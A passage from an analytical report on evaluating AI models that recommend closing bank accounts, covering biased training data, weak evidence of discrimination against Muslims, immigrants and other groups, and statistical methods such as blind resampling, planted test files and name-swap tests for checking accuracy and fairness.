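A bank that wants an AI model to recommend exits might train it on past exits. The FCA's findings suggest that the recorded reason will often be wrong or missing, and the model can't identify which reasons a manual check would have changed. Excluding cases with no file doesn't solve this, because rushed decisions may have left the least paperwork.

Even perfect records would show only what staff decided, not whether those decisions were right. A launderer whom the bank wrongly kept may turn up later in a police inquiry, but an innocent café whose account it wrongly closed just goes elsewhere. The bank therefore learns about customers it should have exited far more often than customers it should have kept, and a model trained on its past decisions will probably be biased towards closing accounts.

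Testing a model against past exit decisions has the same problem. Suppose 200 of a bank's last 1,000 exits were wrong. A model that recommends all 1,000 exits will match the record perfectly, while a better model that clears exactly those 200 customers will score 80%. If the bank chooses the first model and busy reviewers approve its recommendations, those approvals become training data for the next version.

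False information from outside the bank can also end up in a model's training data. Finsbury Park Mosque in London lost its account after being falsely listed as a terrorist organisation, according to the news site Middle East Eye. A model trained on a few exits like that could learn to treat payments to mosques as a warning sign.

It would be safer to test on a smaller set of old cases, perhaps 1,000, that experienced staff decide again from the source records without seeing the original outcome. They could mark a case "can't tell" when the records don't support a decision. At three hours per case, this would take 3,000 hours, or nearly a year's work for two people, which seems reasonable for a system that will affect tens of thousands of customers.

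### How strong the evidence of unfairness is

Many groups report that banks treat them unfairly. These reports are evidence of what happened to customers, but customers usually can't see why it happened. Statistics can show that a group fares worse than others, but the cause may be something else its members have in common, such as where they send money. Proving discrimination requires evidence of the cause, and even a damning comment in a file may not provide it. For example, Brown describes how TD Bank raised concerns about an anti-immigration charity's views while considering it for a pandemic relief loan, but the charity withdrew because it didn't qualify.

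Under Britain's Equality Act, a neutral policy can be unlawful even without proof of a bad motive if it puts people of one religion or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the bank can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Claimants can therefore use statistics to start a case that the bank then has to answer.

#### Muslim customers and charities

The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding (ISPU), which researches American Muslims, surveyed Muslims, Jews and the general public in 2022 about trouble with financial institutions. Chouhoud (2023) found that Muslims were significantly more likely than every other group to report it. According to ISPU's *Crackdown Déjà Vu* (2024), over 25% of Muslims had faced problems, and 30% had had a personal account suspended or closed. The 30% must refer to a smaller group than the 25% does. If that group is the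 Muslims who had faced problems, about 8% of all Muslims surveyed had had an account suspended or closed.

The survey is decent evidence of an association because it asked other groups the same question. It can't show how much of the gap comes from religion and how much from other factors, such as sending money to countries that banks rate as high-risk.

The British evidence is weaker. The Islamic Information's *Debanking in the UK* describes how Iqeel Ahmed regained access to his Halifax account after six weeks by supplying identification. The bank then wrote to end its relationship with him and his wife, and closed their children's savings accounts. Cases like this, and the concern about "Muslim-sounding" names that community representatives raised with the FCA, are good reasons to investigate but can't show how common such closures are.

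Muslim Charities Forum's *Unfair Banking Practices Are Strangling Charities* reports that 68% of Muslim charities had had account requests rejected and 42% had had accounts closed. But only 19 charities answered the survey, according to Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore* (2025), so these percentages probably represent 13 and eight charities. Even if the 19 were a random sample, eight closures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 67%. The sample could also be biased in either direction. Charities with a grievance had more reason to reply, but most feared that being associated with debanking would damage their reputation, which may have kept others from replying.

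The forum cites a Charity Commission finding that 42% of charities in general have banking difficulties, and another survey in which over 90% reported problems within two years. Those surveys used different questions, so the figures don't show whether Muslim charities fare worse. Devex reports that the study behind the 68% figure cites "structural Islamophobia" as the cause, while banks say de-risking is necessary to guard against money laundering and terrorist financing. A fairer test would compare Muslim charities with others of similar size that send money to the same countries.

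The Finsbury Park case is stronger evidence, but it is evidence of a factual error. To prove religious discrimination, someone would have to show that the bank would have checked a church's listing more carefully.

#### Money-transfer firms and adult entertainment

A bank's policy towards an industry can mainly affect one ethnic group. In 2013 Barclays decided to drop many of its money-transfer customers because it feared that firms with weak controls could let launderers and terrorists move money. One of those customers was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis in Britain used to support relatives. The High Court ordered Barclays to keep serving the firm until a trial of its competition claim, and the two sides later settled. Barclays had not singled out Somalis, but a fairness check limited to the bank's own customers would have counted Dahabshiil as one company and missed the families who depended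 on it.

Several firms told the FCA that they would in theory accept customers from the adult entertainment industry, yet it saw examples of the same firms refusing them or closing their accounts, usually on financial crime or reputational grounds. People who then use a personal account for work may reveal their real names to clients and risk blackmail. The FCA also heard reports of banks closing relatives' accounts. Some firms replied that AML duties are hard to balance with financial inclusion, and that they might need to "recalibrate" their controls to avoid excluding acceptable customers by accident. These examples show that some firms did not follow their stated policy, but not how often this happens. Working in a disfavoured trade is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act.

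#### Immigrants in the United States

*As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. The figure counts consumers, not immigrants specifically, and the link to immigration policy is the experts' inference. British banks and building societies made about 39,000 financial crime exits a month in 2024/25, so 20,000 closures over several months in a much larger country is not obviously a surge.

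The inference is still plausible, because the government had just given banks a reason to look harder at immigrants. Trump signed an order in May about how banks treat them, and in June the Treasury advised banks to consider whether a customer uses an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which is for people who file US taxes without a Social Security number. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers", as ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) reported. But a bank that closes an ITIN user's account can still say it was responding to official advice on financial crime.

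An ITIN is a poor guide to immigration status. NCLC's *Top 10 Reasons Why Recent Trump Administration Efforts to Debank Immigrants* (2026), a brief from a consumer law group that opposes the policy, says that foreign students, professors and the spouses of US citizens use ITINs too. It also warns that a lender could break anti-discrimination law by asking only customers with Latino or Asian surnames about their status.

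Banks have never collected citizenship data, so they can't directly compare exit rates for citizens and non-citizens. They could compare exit rates for customers who have ITINs and similar customers who don't. They would also need to record whether the bank or the customer ended each relationship. La República's *El miedo a las deportaciones está alejando a inmigrantes de los bancos* (2026) attributes immigrants' move away from banks to fear of deportation. If many immigrants are closing their own accounts, a reviewer could mistake the drop in their numbers for closures by the bank.

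### Why few complaints prove little

A low complaint rate is weak evidence that a bank's exits are fair, because customers who get no reason have little to complain about except the closure itself. *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (Kerber, 2025) found that fewer than 1% of detailed complaints to the CFPB about closures of checking or savings accounts mentioned political bias. That could mean political closures are rare, or that customers didn't know why they had lost their accounts. Hundreds of complaints in the analysis by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff mentioned poor communication or a lack of explanation.

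Rising complaint numbers are also hard to interpret. Complaints to the CFPB about all products doubled from about 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to CFPB (2026). Some of the growth is unrelated to how banks behave. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* describes TikTok influencers who urged people to file claims for a payout from a settlement that didn't exist. Outsiders may now find it harder to identify the real complaints. In a statement published by the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) in August, a fair housing campaigner accused the CFPB of making consumers' accounts of discrimination "invisible".

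British banks could use the April 2026 rules to look for mistaken closures, because the rules entitle many customers with newer contracts to a reason but not those with older ones. If customers who get a reason complain more often and have a larger share of their complaints upheld, mistakes have probably gone undetected among the customers who weren't given one. New and long-standing customers also differ in other ways, so a bank would have to compare similar accounts.

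### Deciding a random sample again

The most direct way to check accuracy is to have a second reviewer decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposal or the first decision. The second reviewer should get the source records as they stood when the first decision was made. The bank should include customers it kept, or the reviewer will know that every case ended in an exit. When the two decisions differ, a third person has to work out whether one was wrong, because some cases allow two reasonable answers.

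Suppose a bank reviews a random sample of 300 of the 50,000 exits it made last year and finds no errors. If 1% of all the exits were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is no higher than about 1%. But a 1% error rate would mean 500 wrongful exits, and the sample doesn't rule that out.

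| Exits checked, no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Wrongful exits that would allow | Hours, at three per exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2,900 | 150 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 9,000 |

These limits assume that the second reviewer spots every error. If the reviewer spots only half of them, the limits double, so there could be up to about 1,000 wrongful exits even with the clean sample of 300. If the café owner's explanation never reached the file, both reviewers will miss it. The bank could ask some of the sampled customers the question that nobody asked before the exit, as long as the nominated officer agrees that this is safe.

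A sample large enough for the whole bank can be far too small for one group. If 5% of the exited customers are Muslim, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if the review finds no errors in those 15 cases, the error rate for Muslim customers could still be 18%. The bank would therefore have to sample extra cases from any group it is worried about.

### Planting cases with known answers

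A bank can find out how many errors its reviewers miss by writing files that contain one. It might take a file like the charity's, with a sanctions match that the date of birth disproves, and put 40 variations into the ordinary queue. If reviewers approve the exit in 12 of them, they probably miss somewhere between 17% and 47% of errors of that kind. (Someone has to remove the files before operations staff send out letters to people who don't exist.)

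A bank can test the agent for bias by giving it the same file twice and changing only the customer's name. If the agent recommends exit more often for Muslim names over a thousand pairs, the names caused the difference, because nothing else changed. This is better evidence of cause than a survey, and running a thousand pairs costs little.

A clean result would show only that the customer's name did not affect the outcome. The agent could still treat payments to Pakistan or donations to a mosque as warning signs, and the bank would need other pairs to test for those. Planted cases contain only the mistakes their designers thought of. Reviewers may also learn to recognise these cases, particularly if the invented customers write tidier emails than real ones.

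### Comparing groups

Suppose a bank exits 400 of 100,000 customers in one group and 80 of 10,000 in another. The rates are 0.4% and 0.8%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The gap could still arise without unfair treatment if, for example, mule recruiters target young people and the second group has a larger share of them.

The usual remedy is to compare customers who are alike in other ways. But if the bank compares only customers with the same risk score, the gap may disappear because the score itself is unfair to the second group. It is safer to match customers on facts such as age, product and payment size, and then examine the score separately.

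The bank should also compare how often it reverses exits in each group. If it reverses 8 of 40 challenged exits in the first group and 5 of 10 in the second, it may have been closing the second group's accounts on weaker evidence. Perhaps, though, only the people with the strongest cases in that group complained, and ten complaints are too few to tell. Ombudsman uphold rates have the same weakness. Error rates from the blind sample are a better basis for comparison because they don't depend on who complains.

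### Looking at cases the agent did not flag

Someone also has to review files that the agent never flagged, because checks on exits can't find launderers it missed or show whether it failed to flag the same behaviour in other customers.

Random sampling works badly for finding missed launderers because they are rare. The invented bank in the earlier base-rate example would have 200 of them among about 989,000 unflagged customers, so a random sample of 300 files would probably contain none. Reviewers will find more by looking at customers who scored just below the threshold or whom the police or another bank later reported, though neither group is typical of all unflagged customers.

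To test fairness, the bank can match each exited customer with an unflagged one whose payments look similar. In the example of the 100 cafés, this would add some of the 75 unopened files to the review. If a reviewer found the same unexplained cash in both files, they would have to ask why the agent had flagged only one.
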